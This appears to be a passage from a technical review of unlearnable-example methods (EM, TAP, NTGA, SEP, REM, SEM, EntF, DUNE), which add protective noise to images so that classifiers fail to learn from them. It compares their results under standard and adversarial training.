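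Another experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the view that EM depends only loosely on the protected images. They made class-wise noise from ImageNet photographs and added it to CIFAR-10, matching the classes by appearance (Siamese cats for cats, zebras for horses). Three different networks trained on the result scored around 10% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Class-wise random noise also did serious damage, although a trainer could avoid the damage by stopping training early. A consistent pattern for each class may therefore matter more than what the surrogate learned about the images.

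### TAP: imitating another class

Fowl and colleagues train the surrogate once on clean images and then freeze its parameters, $\theta^*$. They take 250 PGD steps for each image, using one of two objectives:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i)).$$

The untargeted version, on the left, moves the image away from its own class in whatever direction works best. The targeted version moves it towards a wrong class $g(y_i)$, which is the same for all images with label $y_i$, so all dogs might move towards "cat". The resulting images are adversarial examples, which people normally use to fool a trained model.

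EM and TAP both work, even though EM lowers the loss and TAP raises it. In the hand example, the loss-raising noise for a cat is $\tfrac{8}{255}\times(-1,+1,-1)$, the surrogate's pattern for "dog". The published image still has the label "cat", so a new classifier that relies on the noise learns to label the dog pattern "cat", and its weights point in the direction $(-1,+1,-1)$. It gives a clean cat a score of $-0.3$ and classifies it as a dog.

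Fowl and colleagues found the same reversal in deep networks. When they added noise that moved dog images towards "cat", a network trained on those images classified clean cats as dogs. ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the noisy training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean versions.

Relabelling the noisy images with the classes they imitated had raised test accuracy to 75.69%. The surrogate supplied those labels, so the network could have improved by learning the surrogate's class boundaries from them, even if the noise held no useful features. To check this, Fowl and colleagues had the surrogate label house-number photographs and trained a network on those. That network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower, so the useful information must be in the noisy images themselves.

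The choice of target matters more when there are many classes. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted and targeted versions gave similar accuracies of 6.25% and 7.25%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the untargeted version lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the targeted version lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise pushes images of many classes towards the same few wrong classes, and so predicts the label poorly.

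Huang and colleagues had already tried loss-raising noise and concluded that it does not work when each image has its own noise. They used 20 steps instead of 250, which probably explains much of the disagreement. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) compares targeted noise made with Fowl and colleagues' code at different step counts and lists two accuracies for each. The lower accuracy fell from 61.84% with 10 steps to 11.59% with 100 and 8.15% with 250. The higher one fell from 83.43% with 10 steps to 45.02% with 100, then rose to 57.30% with 250.

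### NTGA: a formula in place of the network

TAP's surrogate never trains on the noise, so the method doesn't account for how that training would change a model. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) includes this effect, but replaces the network with a formula for how a network would train.

The formula uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similar two images are to a given type of network. For images $x$ and $x'$, it compares how each network output would respond to small changes in the parameters:

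$$k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\big].$$

If the value is large, a training step on one image also changes the prediction for the other. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting parameters and stays constant during training. The average prediction then has an exact formula. With one training image $x$, its label $y$ and learning rate $\eta$, the prediction for another image $v$ after training time $t$ is

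$$\bar f(v;t)=\frac{k(v,x)}{k(x,x)}\big(1-e^{-\eta\,k(x,x)\,t}\big)\,y .$$

The prediction starts at zero and approaches a share of the label that depends on how similar the two images are. For a whole training set $X$ with labels $Y$, and a set $V$ of clean images held back for checking, the numbers become matrices:

$$\bar f(V;t)=K_{VX}K_{XX}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{XX}t}\big)Y .$$

The owner now adds noise to $X$ to raise the loss of these predictions on $V$, which Yuan and Wu do in ten PGD steps. Differentiating the formula gives the effect of the noise on the fully trained model without going back through the training steps. NTGA therefore stays closest of the four methods to the original two-level objective, although the network it models is idealised.

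The matrix $K_{XX}$ has a row and a column for every training image, so Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images. Within a block, the noise on each image affects the predictions that the others produce. When the noise was made with a kernel for fully connected networks, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 89.78% with each image as its own block to 80.34% with blocks of 100 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000.

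The owner must also choose the training time $t$ at which the noise should do the most harm. In the best setting, with a kernel for convolutional networks and a small $t$, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 91.92% to 33.29%. With $t$ set to infinity, it fell only to 81.45%. Yuan and Wu explain that people stop training in practice long before such noise takes effect.

### SEP: many stages of one network

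*Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) starts from TAP's targeted step but uses 15 surrogates, all from a single training run of 120 epochs, or passes through the data. The owner saves a copy of the network every eight epochs and averages the gradients from the copies.

This helps only if the copies give different gradients. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients for the same image were nearly at right angles from one copy to the next, about as different as those from separate network designs. They also replaced TAP's loss. In a well-trained network, the values in the last layer before the output cluster around one average for each class. SEP moves each image towards the average of a wrong class:

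$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big\|h_k(x_i+\delta_i)-c_k(g(y_i))\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h_k$ gives the last-layer values in copy $k$ and $c_k$ their average for the wrong class. A final refinement evens out the differences between the copies' gradients.

At the usual budget of 8/255, SEP lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 4.73%. Its advantage over TAP was much clearer at 2/255, where both methods used about the same computation. Accuracy there was 41.35% with TAP and 19.92% with averaging over saved copies. Adding the new loss lowered it to 16.91%, and the refinement lowered it to 14.68%.

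Chen and colleagues also checked how other networks classified the noisy images during training. DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 mostly misclassified images with SEP noise, although the noise was generated with ResNet-18. They classified images with AR noise much as they did clean ones. This supports Fang and colleagues' premise that pixel-level noise has little to do with the features of the data, at least for AR. AR noise still lowers accuracy to about 12%, so noise can work without resembling those features.

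### Results under standard training

Fang and colleagues tested EM, NTGA and TAP under the same conditions. The table lists their results and those of the original papers. Each number is the percent accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images after standard training.

| Training images | Fang and colleagues | Original papers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66 | 91.92 to 94.77 |
| EM | 13.20 | 19.93 |
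| NTGA | 16.27 | 33.29 |
| TAP | 22.51 | 6.25 |
| SEP | not tested | 4.73 |

All the methods work, but their ranking varies between tests. TAP is the weakest of the three in Fang and colleagues' test, although it beat EM by more than 13 points in the original results. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used a pre-trained ResNet-50 and found the same order as Fang and colleagues. Accuracy was 30.76% with EM, 55.32% with NTGA and 76.56% with TAP. The higher figures probably reflect what the network learned in pre-training. Accuracy with pixel-level noise fell within the same range, at 32.21% for OPS, 47.30% for LSP and 57.95% for AR.

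### Robust and non-robust features

To say that a surrogate "learns data features" means that its parameters come to reflect patterns that predict the label. Its gradients then carry those patterns into the noise, as the signs of $w$ did in the hand example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make the idea precise for two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $\varphi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

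$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|a\|_\infty\le\rho}y\,\varphi(x+a)\Big]>0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose that two linear features both have an average agreement of 0.5. The worst change lowers this by $\rho$ times the sum of the feature's absolute weights. If that sum is 10 for one feature, its agreement at $\rho=8/255$ is still $0.5-0.31=0.19$. If the sum is 100 for the other, its agreement falls to $0.5-3.14=-2.64$, so it now points to the wrong class. Nothing in standard training favours either feature, but adversarial training penalises the second.

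Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They moved each image slightly towards another class, as TAP does, and labelled it as that class. Every label looked wrong to a person. A network trained on these images still did well on ordinary test images, so the small changes must have contained real information about the new class. TAP makes the same kind of image but keeps the original label.

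Later work qualifies this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary image content. If they are, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial examples use no features of the data and only exploit blind spots in one network. TAP cannot depend mainly on such blind spots, because its noise also works on networks whose designs and starting parameters differ from the surrogate's.

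### Why the noise should fail against adversarial training

Fang and colleagues argue that a surrogate trained in the ordinary way learns non-robust features, so its noise misleads only models that rely on those features. Standard training produces such models, but Tao and colleagues explained that adversarial training discourages this reliance.

Huang and colleagues had already proposed this explanation for EM, after adversarial training restored accuracy to about 85%. One of their tests supports it. When they raised the noise budget to 24/255 but kept the adversarial radius at 8/255, Tao and colleagues' guarantee no longer applied, yet the model still reached 79% accuracy. Something else must have protected it, and reliance on robust features is a plausible explanation.

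The argument fits TAP and SEP best, because their surrogates learn from clean images. It fits EM less well, because EM's surrogate trains mostly on its own noise and because noise made from a different dataset also worked. In Fang and colleagues' measurements, adversarial training defeated noise from some ordinary surrogates much more easily than noise from others. At an adversarial radius of 1/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.16% with TAP, close to the 93.74% for clean data, but 41.53% with NTGA and 22.08% with EM. At 4/255, all three were within two points of clean data. These differences are compatible with the argument, since whether a feature counts as robust depends on the radius, but we could not predict them from how the owner trained the surrogate.

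## Surrogate models built to withstand adversarial training

When a model is adversarially trained with a radius of 4/255, noise from ordinary surrogates barely lowers its accuracy. REM, SEM, EntF and a method by Fang and colleagues try to fix this by using adversarial training to generate the noise. They apply it at different points in the process, and researchers disagree about where it helps.

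### REM: lowering the loss after the trainer's search

EM lowers the loss on the noisy images, but a trainer who uses adversarial training never trains on those images, only on worsened versions of them. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tracked the loss during such training. EM noise lowered it much less than in standard training, and as the adversarial radius grew, the loss became the same as on clean data. Their generator, REM, therefore lowers the loss on the worsened images:

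$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le r}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+a_i),\,y_i).$$

The inner maximization simulates the trainer's search for the most harmful change $a_i$ within $r$, the adversarial radius that the owner expects the trainer to use. The middle minimization searches for noise $\delta_i$ that keeps the loss low even with that change. The outer minimization trains the surrogate.

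The owner cannot differentiate the inner maximum directly, so they search for it with PGD, hold the resulting $a_i$ fixed, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise.

Noise from this formula stopped working when the trainer used ordinary random crops and flips. Fu and colleagues therefore average over such transformations $t$ when they update the noise:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le r}\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+a_i),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

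For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

```
start with an untrained surrogate
repeat 5,000 times
    take a batch of 128 images and initial noise
    repeat 10 times
        for each of 5 random crops and flips of the noisy images:
            take 10 PGD steps that raise the loss
            compute the gradient for the noise
        average the 5 gradients and take one step that lowers the loss
    crop and flip the noisy images once more
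    take 10 PGD steps that raise the loss
    update the surrogate on the worsened images
```

The owner then freezes the surrogate and uses it to make the final noise for every image. The nested loops take about 500 search steps per surrogate update, which makes REM slow.

REM needs both the search and the averaging. Under adversarial training with a radius of 4/255, ResNet-18 reached 89.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on clean data. It reached 89.15% when the owner averaged over transformations but set $r$ to zero, and 89.41% when the owner used the search without averaging. Using both lowered accuracy to 48.16%. Under standard training, the effect of averaging depended on $r$. Averaging lowered accuracy from 29.15% to 20.60% for noise made with $r = 2/255$, but raised it from 18.55% to 27.09% for noise made with $r = 4/255$.

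### Why the noise budget must exceed the adversarial radius

Tao and colleagues' guarantee also limits the owner. If the radius $r$ is at least as large as the noise budget $\epsilon$, the search can undo any noise, so no choice of $\delta_i$ brings the worst loss below the loss on the clean image. In the hand example with the linear surrogate, loss-lowering noise of 8/255 raised the score of the cat image from 0.60 to 0.71. A search with radius 4/255, half the noise budget, can undo half of that increase, leaving a score of 0.655 and a loss of 0.418, still below the clean loss of 0.437. A search with radius 8/255 can undo the whole increase.

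The size of the budget relative to the radius can matter as much as the type of surrogate. When Fu and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255 and kept the trainer's radius at 4/255, noise from some ordinary surrogates became effective. Accuracy fell to 41.95% with EM and 32.80% with NTGA, both lower than REM had achieved with half the budget. TAP still failed, leaving accuracy at 87.60%. At a radius of 8/255, REM was again clearly more effective than EM. Accuracy was 36.37% with REM, 64.71% with EM and 84.79% with clean data.

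The owner must also guess the trainer's adversarial-training radius. When the trainer used 4/255, REM noise made for a radius of 2/255 left accuracy at 75.14%, about 27 points higher than with noise made for 4/255. Fu and colleagues recommend setting $r$ to half the noise budget, which worked consistently across the radii they tested.

### The dispute over why REM works

REM uses adversarial perturbations twice, once when it updates the noise and once when it updates the surrogate. Fu and colleagues attribute its success to the first use, since the noise is trained to keep the loss low under attack. Fang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that REM works because of the second use, adversarial training of the surrogate, which appears in REM's code but not in its theory. As they read REM's formula, it trains the surrogate in the standard way, so the surrogate should learn non-robust features and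 REM should fail.

Fang and colleagues reproduce the relevant lines of code in the supplement to their later paper. Before each update of the surrogate, the code adversarially perturbs the noisy images with PGD. Fang and colleagues call this an additional maximisation and conclude that the paper and the code have different objectives.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the outer minimum in REM's formula applies to the loss at $x_i+\delta_i+a_i$, which already includes the adversarial perturbation $a_i$. The algorithm in Fu and colleagues' paper also includes the step that Fang and colleagues found in the code. REM therefore trains its surrogate adversarially in both the paper and the code.

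The experiment by Fang and colleagues still shows what happens without that step. When they aimed the noise at adversarially worsened images but trained the surrogate in the standard way, accuracy at a radius of 4/255 was 88.70%, almost the same as with EM. With the released code it was 48.16%. At smaller radii, the version with a standard surrogate was weaker than EM, with accuracy of 37.42% at 1/255, compared with 22.08% with EM.

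In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the same test and its reverse, in which only the surrogate trains on adversarial changes. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an adversarial radius of 4/255.

| Changes used when updating the surrogate | Changes used when updating the noise | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial | adversarial (REM) | 46.72 |
| none | adversarial | 88.28 |
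| adversarial | none | 37.90 |
| adversarial | random (SEM) | 30.26 |

The second row agrees with Fang and colleagues' result to within half a point. In the third row, removing the adversarial changes from the noise updates improved protection by almost nine points. Fu and colleagues' explanation therefore appears to be wrong. The part of REM that they designed to make the noise robust weakens it, and the benefit comes from the surrogate.

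Liu, Xu and colleagues also saved surrogates and noise at several stages of a REM run and measured how well each resisted adversarial changes. More resistant surrogates gave much stronger protection, while more resistant noise tended to give weaker protection. This is weaker evidence than the ablation, because the surrogate and noise both change during the run, so either correlation could reflect some other effect of longer training.

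An adversarially trained surrogate may not be enough to protect the data. According to the published algorithm, REM without averaging over crops and flips also uses such a surrogate, yet it gave almost no protection. That version also used adversarial changes in the noise updates, which were harmful in the ablation, so these results don't show whether averaging would still be necessary without those changes.

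### SEM: random changes to the noise

SEM, short for stable error-minimising noise, keeps REM's adversarially trained surrogate but replaces the search in the noise updates with random changes. The owner solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\,u}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+u),\,y_i\big)\Big],$$

where each value of $u$ is a random number between $-r$ and $r$. The surrogate's update is the same as in REM. Drawing a random number is much cheaper than running a ten-step search, so SEM also saves most of REM's computing time.

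Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that REM's noise fits too closely to the worst-case changes, which are all much alike, and that random changes expose it to more variety. The ablation indicates that the replacement helps but does not test this explanation directly. Dropping the adversarial changes lowered accuracy from 46.72% to 37.90%, just over half of SEM's gain over REM. Adding random changes lowered it by another 7.6 points.

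SEM also depends on a good guess of the trainer's radius. When the trainer used a radius of 4/255, noise made for 1/255 left accuracy at 67.52%, compared with 31.92% for noise made for 4/255. The mismatch more than doubled the accuracy, though Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the effect of a mismatch as slight. They also report 89.30% accuracy with a random radius of zero, which seems to contradict the 37.90% in the ablation. The likeliest explanation is that they changed the surrogate's adversarial radius along with the random one, so a setting of zero meant standard training for the surrogate.

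### Fang and colleagues' min-max-min method

Fang and colleagues reached a similar design. They first compute the noise by plain loss minimisation, as in EM:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i).$$

They then train the surrogate adversarially on the noisy images, with one extra term:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le r}\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+a_i),y_i)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_\theta(x_i)[k]-\frac1K\Big)^2\Big].$$

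The two stages alternate for each batch. The first minimises over the noise without an adversary. The second, which consists of the maximum and the outer minimum, simulates adversarial training on the result.

The extra term is the average randomness constraint. $K$ is the number of classes, and $f_\theta(x_i)[k]$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$ for the clean image. The term is zero when the surrogate gives every class the same probability, which amounts to guessing. With ten classes, its maximum is 0.09, when the surrogate is certain of one class. The term therefore penalizes the surrogate for learning anything that works on clean images. Fang and colleagues added it because REM's surrogate still became fairly accurate on clean test images while generating noise.

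Their 2023 method offers a partial check on how much the randomness term contributes. It keeps the same two stages but replaces that term with a separately trained network, which estimates the changes that make an image more typical of its class. This estimate is used to craft noise that draws the images of a class together. At a radius of 4/255, Fang and colleagues reported accuracy of 29.20% on CIFAR-10, 22.35% on CIFAR-100 and 29.28% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet for the earlier method. The later method reduced accuracy further on CIFAR-10, to 23.12%, but slightly less on the other two, to 23.00% and 31.64%. Both beat REM on all three datasets, which suggests that the design they share matters more than either addition.

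### EntF: overlapping features

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, do not try to lower the loss. Their generator, EntF, makes images of different classes look alike to a robust network. Wen and colleagues' released code does this in three steps:

1. Train a reference network adversarially on the clean images, with a radius of 4/255.
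2. Compute the average feature values, or centroid, of each class in that network.
3. Use PGD to move each image's features away from the centroid of its own class or towards that of another class.

Li and colleagues describe the two versions of the last step, which have the names EntF-push and EntF-pull. If $h$ gives the reference network's features, $\mu_y$ is the centroid of class $y$, and $y_i'$ is the nearest other class, the objectives are

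$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|h(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i}\|_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|h(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i'}\|_2 .$$

The second resembles SEP, which also moves images towards the average of a wrong class but takes its features from networks with standard training.

Wen and colleagues use EntF to challenge the rule that the noise budget must exceed the adversarial training radius. With both set to 8/255, their noise lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points. They calculate that this drop is seven times what earlier methods achieved and the same as discarding 83% of the training data would cause.

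Their result is compatible with Tao and colleagues' guarantee, which protects only a trainer whose model reaches a low loss on the worsened images. If the classes overlap in their robust features, the model may never do so. The guarantee therefore limits noise that works by lowering the loss, as REM's does, but can fail against noise that makes the training task harder. The effect of such noise has been small so far, since a model that loses 13 points has still learned most of the task.

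Fang and colleagues could not reproduce even this effect. In their tests, EntF left accuracy on CIFAR-10 within half a point of the clean result at every radius, including zero, although the budget was now twice the largest radius. They argue that noise computed from features alone cannot protect data for classification. That does not hold in general, because SEP targets features and works well under standard training. EntF may instead have failed because they gave it only 10 PGD steps, compared with 250 for TAP, which is itself much weaker with few steps.

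### Results by radius

The table gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for each method. ResNet-18 is both the surrogate and the target, the noise budget is 8/255, and the robust noise is made for a radius of 4/255. The SEM results come from Liu, Xu and colleagues, and the others come from Fang and colleagues.

| Trainer's radius | Clean | EM | REM | EntF | SEM | Min-max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
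| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.93 | 94.65 | 10.52 | 12.71 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 30.00 | 93.56 | 12.16 | 14.71 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 30.04 | 92.00 | 21.68 | 15.38 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 31.75 | 91.04 | 23.43 | 15.51 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 | 89.52 | 31.92 | 23.12 |

REM, SEM and the min-max-min method all keep accuracy below 50% at a radius where EM is useless. SEM and the min-max-min method match or beat EM under standard training. Both are also consistently better than REM. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, SEM did slightly better than the min-max-min method, reducing accuracy to 20.25%, compared with 23.00%. On the ImageNet subset it did worse, with 37.82% compared with 31.64%.

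These papers provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. Fang and colleagues, in both of their papers, and Liu, Xu and colleagues report exactly the same figures for clean data, EM, TAP and NTGA as Fu and colleagues, so the later papers almost certainly reused one set of measurements.

An ordinary surrogate can also produce noise that survives adversarial training on some data. Liu, Xu and colleagues used 1,020 training photographs of ten people's faces. A network adversarially trained on clean photographs at a radius of 4/255 recognised 50.56% of the test images. Accuracy fell to 11.11% with SEM, 11.48% with REM and 19.72% with EM, which uses an ordinary surrogate. These figures are rough estimates because the test set had only 180 photographs.

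Protecting only part of the data weakens the robust methods too. Fang and colleagues put their noise on 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. At a radius of 2/255, the network reached 83.32% accuracy, almost the same as with the clean fifth alone (83.37%), so the protected images added nothing. At 4/255, it reached 84.84%, compared with 79.41% for the clean fifth alone, so it had learned something from the protected images. With REM it learned more and reached 87.17%.

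### Transfer between architectures

Fang and colleagues generated noise with four surrogate models and tested it on five target networks at a radius of 4/255. Each cell lists the CIFAR-10 accuracy for REM, followed by the accuracy for the min-max-min method.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.60 / 63.11 | 74.73 / 67.50 | 74.16 / 64.37 | 77.63 / 61.02 | 74.94 / 65.65 |
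| ResNet-18 | 65.23 / 37.78 | 48.16 / 23.12 | 40.65 / 19.30 | 82.38 / 72.42 | 48.39 / 18.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.88 / 49.33 | 44.27 / 39.95 | 37.79 / 36.50 | 82.01 / 79.69 | 42.09 / 41.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.30 / 61.41 | 69.62 / 58.77 | 66.42 / 58.55 | 60.51 / 58.66 | 72.09 / 63.38 |
| None (clean data) | 87.51 | 89.51 | 89.79 | 83.27 | 91.21 |

Noise made with ResNet-18 works well on other ResNets but poorly on DenseNet-121. REM leaves that network with 82.38% accuracy, less than a point below its accuracy with clean data. SEM lowers it to 77.85%, and the min-max-min method lowers it further, to 72.42%.

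Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 may be partly responsible, since it does worse than the other networks in adversarial training even on clean data. The results in the table fit better with a mismatch between surrogate and target. When DenseNet-121 is also the surrogate, its accuracy falls to about 60% with either method, but the noise is then much weaker against ResNets.

The advantage of the min-max-min method also depends on the surrogate. Averaged over the five targets, it lowers accuracy by about 23 points more than REM when the noise is generated with ResNet-18, but by 2 points more with ResNet-50. The headline comparison at 4/255 uses the surrogate that shows the largest difference.

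The results also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes all random choices in a run. Fang and colleagues used seed 42 for their main results and repeated the test with two other seeds in the supplement. With those seeds, DenseNet-121 reached 64.65% and 68.01% accuracy with REM noise from ResNet-18, and 60.82% and 57.21% with noise from their min-max-min method. REM's near-total failure on this network in the main results is therefore partly due to the choice of seed. The results on ResNet-18 varied much less, from 42.31% to 48.16% for REM and from 22.15% to 27.71% for the min-max-min method.

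### Dual-branch noise

A 2026 generator achieves robustness without adversarial training in its objective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, call it DUNE. It adds two kinds of noise to each image:

$$x_i'=x_i+\delta_i+c_{y_i}.$$

The first part, $\delta_i$, is much like TAP's noise. It moves the image towards a wrong class within the usual budget of 8/255, using the average gradient of five pre-trained ResNet-18 models. The wrong class is always three places after the true class in the list of classes.

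The second part, $c_{y_i}$, is three numbers per class that shift the red, green and blue values of the whole image. The owner finds them with particle swarm optimisation, a gradient-free search in which a group of candidates moves towards the best values found so far. The search scores each candidate by how strongly the five networks assign 1,000 shifted images to the wrong class, and penalises shifts that make the images look too different from the originals.

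Wang and colleagues compared DUNE with earlier generators in three runs each. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy was 24.96% with DUNE, 32.43% with SEM, 59.12% with REM and 69.72% with EM. DUNE's lead over the next-best method was much larger on VGG-19, which none of these methods used as a surrogate. VGG-19 reached 21.72% with DUNE, but 65.03% with SEM and 63.54% with REM, only slightly below the 65.58% with EM. On 100 ImageNet classes, DUNE lowered accuracy to 15.00%, compared with 31.65% for REM.

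The colour shift accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. In an ablation on ResNet-18 under adversarial training, using all five networks, accuracy was 77.50% with only the first kind of noise, 28.96% with only the colour shift, and 24.41% with both. With a single network, the combination gave 40.70%, so averaging over several networks also lowers accuracy considerably.

DUNE outperforms SEM and REM, but under a looser noise budget. It limits its colour shift by similarity scores and applies the 8/255 limit only to the rest of the noise, so the total change can be larger than SEM and REM allow. Adversarial training cannot cancel a uniform shift larger than its perturbation radius. The shift is also the same for every image in a class, so one clean original would reveal that class's shift.

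Wang and colleagues tested a trainer who knows the method but has no clean originals. When the trainer added random colour shifts and random noise during training, accuracy stayed below 30% on four networks. Replacing the random noise with adversarial training helped the trainer somewhat more.

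## What models learn from the two kinds of noise

Several groups have examined both the noise and the networks trained on it, and the differences they found rarely match the division between pixel-level and surrogate-model noise. Fang and colleagues argue that surrogate noise carries features of the data and pixel-level noise does not. If so, networks should learn different things from the two kinds.

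### Noise as a shortcut

Yu and colleagues first tested noise from model-based generators, including DeepConfuse, an early method that trains a second network to produce the noise. They separated the noise patterns from the photographs, gave each pattern the label of its image, and checked how well simple classifiers could fit them. The table gives training accuracies in percent.

| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
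|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepConfuse noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NTGA noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| EM noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TAP noise, targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TAP noise, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |

The result for clean images shows that a linear model cannot memorise the training set, so the noise must contain a real regularity. The surrogates might have caused this regularity, because their usual activation function, ReLU, makes a network piecewise linear. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with the smooth function tanh for EM and TAP, and the linear fits hardly changed.

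They connected this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a signal that predicts the label in training but not in real use. Most known shortcuts arise by accident when data is collected. For example, one network recognised cows by the grass behind them and failed when the grass was missing. Unlearnable noise would be a deliberate shortcut, but it is faint and mixed with the content of the image, so it was not obvious that a network would rely on it instead of the content.

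A property shared by several working generators may be a by-product that does no harm itself, which is why Yu and colleagues built LSP. They concluded from its success that linear separability is sufficient, but their control without patches failed, so separability is not always sufficient. LSP also cannot show that separability is necessary, because that would require all noise without it to fail.

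### Noise that a linear model cannot read

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that AR noise works without being linearly separable. A linear model could fit only 39.58% of AR's noise patterns, compared with 53.88% of clean images and almost 100% of the patterns from every other generator they tested. A small convolutional network can still detect AR's rule, so they suggest that effective noise must be simple but not necessarily linear.

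CUDA is a second counterexample in principle, as its two-class model shows. Filtering changes a point $x$ of class $y$ by $(A_y-I)x$. If both classes have their clean centre at zero, their changes are also centred at zero and differ only in how they spread around it. A flat boundary cannot separate two sets of changes with the same centre, but a curved one can use the difference in spread. Real classes differ in their average image, so a linear model might still separate some of CUDA's noise by class.

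These tests use the noise alone, but the trainer sees only the complete noisy images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also fitted linear models to those images. The models could fit 100% of the images with EM, LSP or OPS noise, 77.21% with REM, 62.40% with TAP and 53.97% with AR, which is almost the same as for clean images. They could fit only 31.48% with NTGA, but that result is unreliable because *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.02%. By this measure, the pixel-level generators LSP and OPS belong with EM, while AR is closer to TAP.

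The same grouping appears when the target model has no convolutional layers. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer fully connected network, which reached 56.15% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. AR and TAP noise barely changed its accuracy (56.75% and 55.78%), but EM noise lowered it to 32.50%. AR's rule suits sliding filters, and Zhu and colleagues computed the TAP noise with a ResNet-18, so both kinds of noise probably depend on patterns that only a convolutional network or something similar can detect.

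### What a poisoned network still knows

A network with low test accuracy may still compute useful features in its earlier layers, because its last layer, which turns features into labels, may ignore them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on noisy images for 60 epochs and saving a copy after each one. They retrained only the last layer of each copy on 5,000 clean images and recorded the best accuracy among the copies. They used an untrained network as the baseline, because even random features contain some information.

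| Noise in the training data | Kind of generator | Best accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | model-based | 69.99 |
| Random, one pattern per class | pixel-level | 66.79 |
| AR | pixel-level | 58.73 |
| NTGA | model-based | 57.12 |
| OPS | pixel-level | 47.70 |
| LSP | pixel-level | 43.31 |
| REM | model-based | 41.02 |
| EM | model-based | 39.56 |
| Untrained network | none | 35.97 |
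| EM, one pattern per class | model-based | 34.09 |

Both families are spread over most of the range. EM and REM are close to the untrained network, which suggests that surrogate noise does not generally teach networks features of the data.

High scores can have two causes. With TAP and NTGA, the features kept improving throughout training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute TAP's result to its noise, which consists of patterns that models really use for classification. This agrees with Fowl and colleagues' relabelling test. With AR and random noise, the network learned useful features from the images only in the first few epochs, then lost them as it came to rely on the noise.

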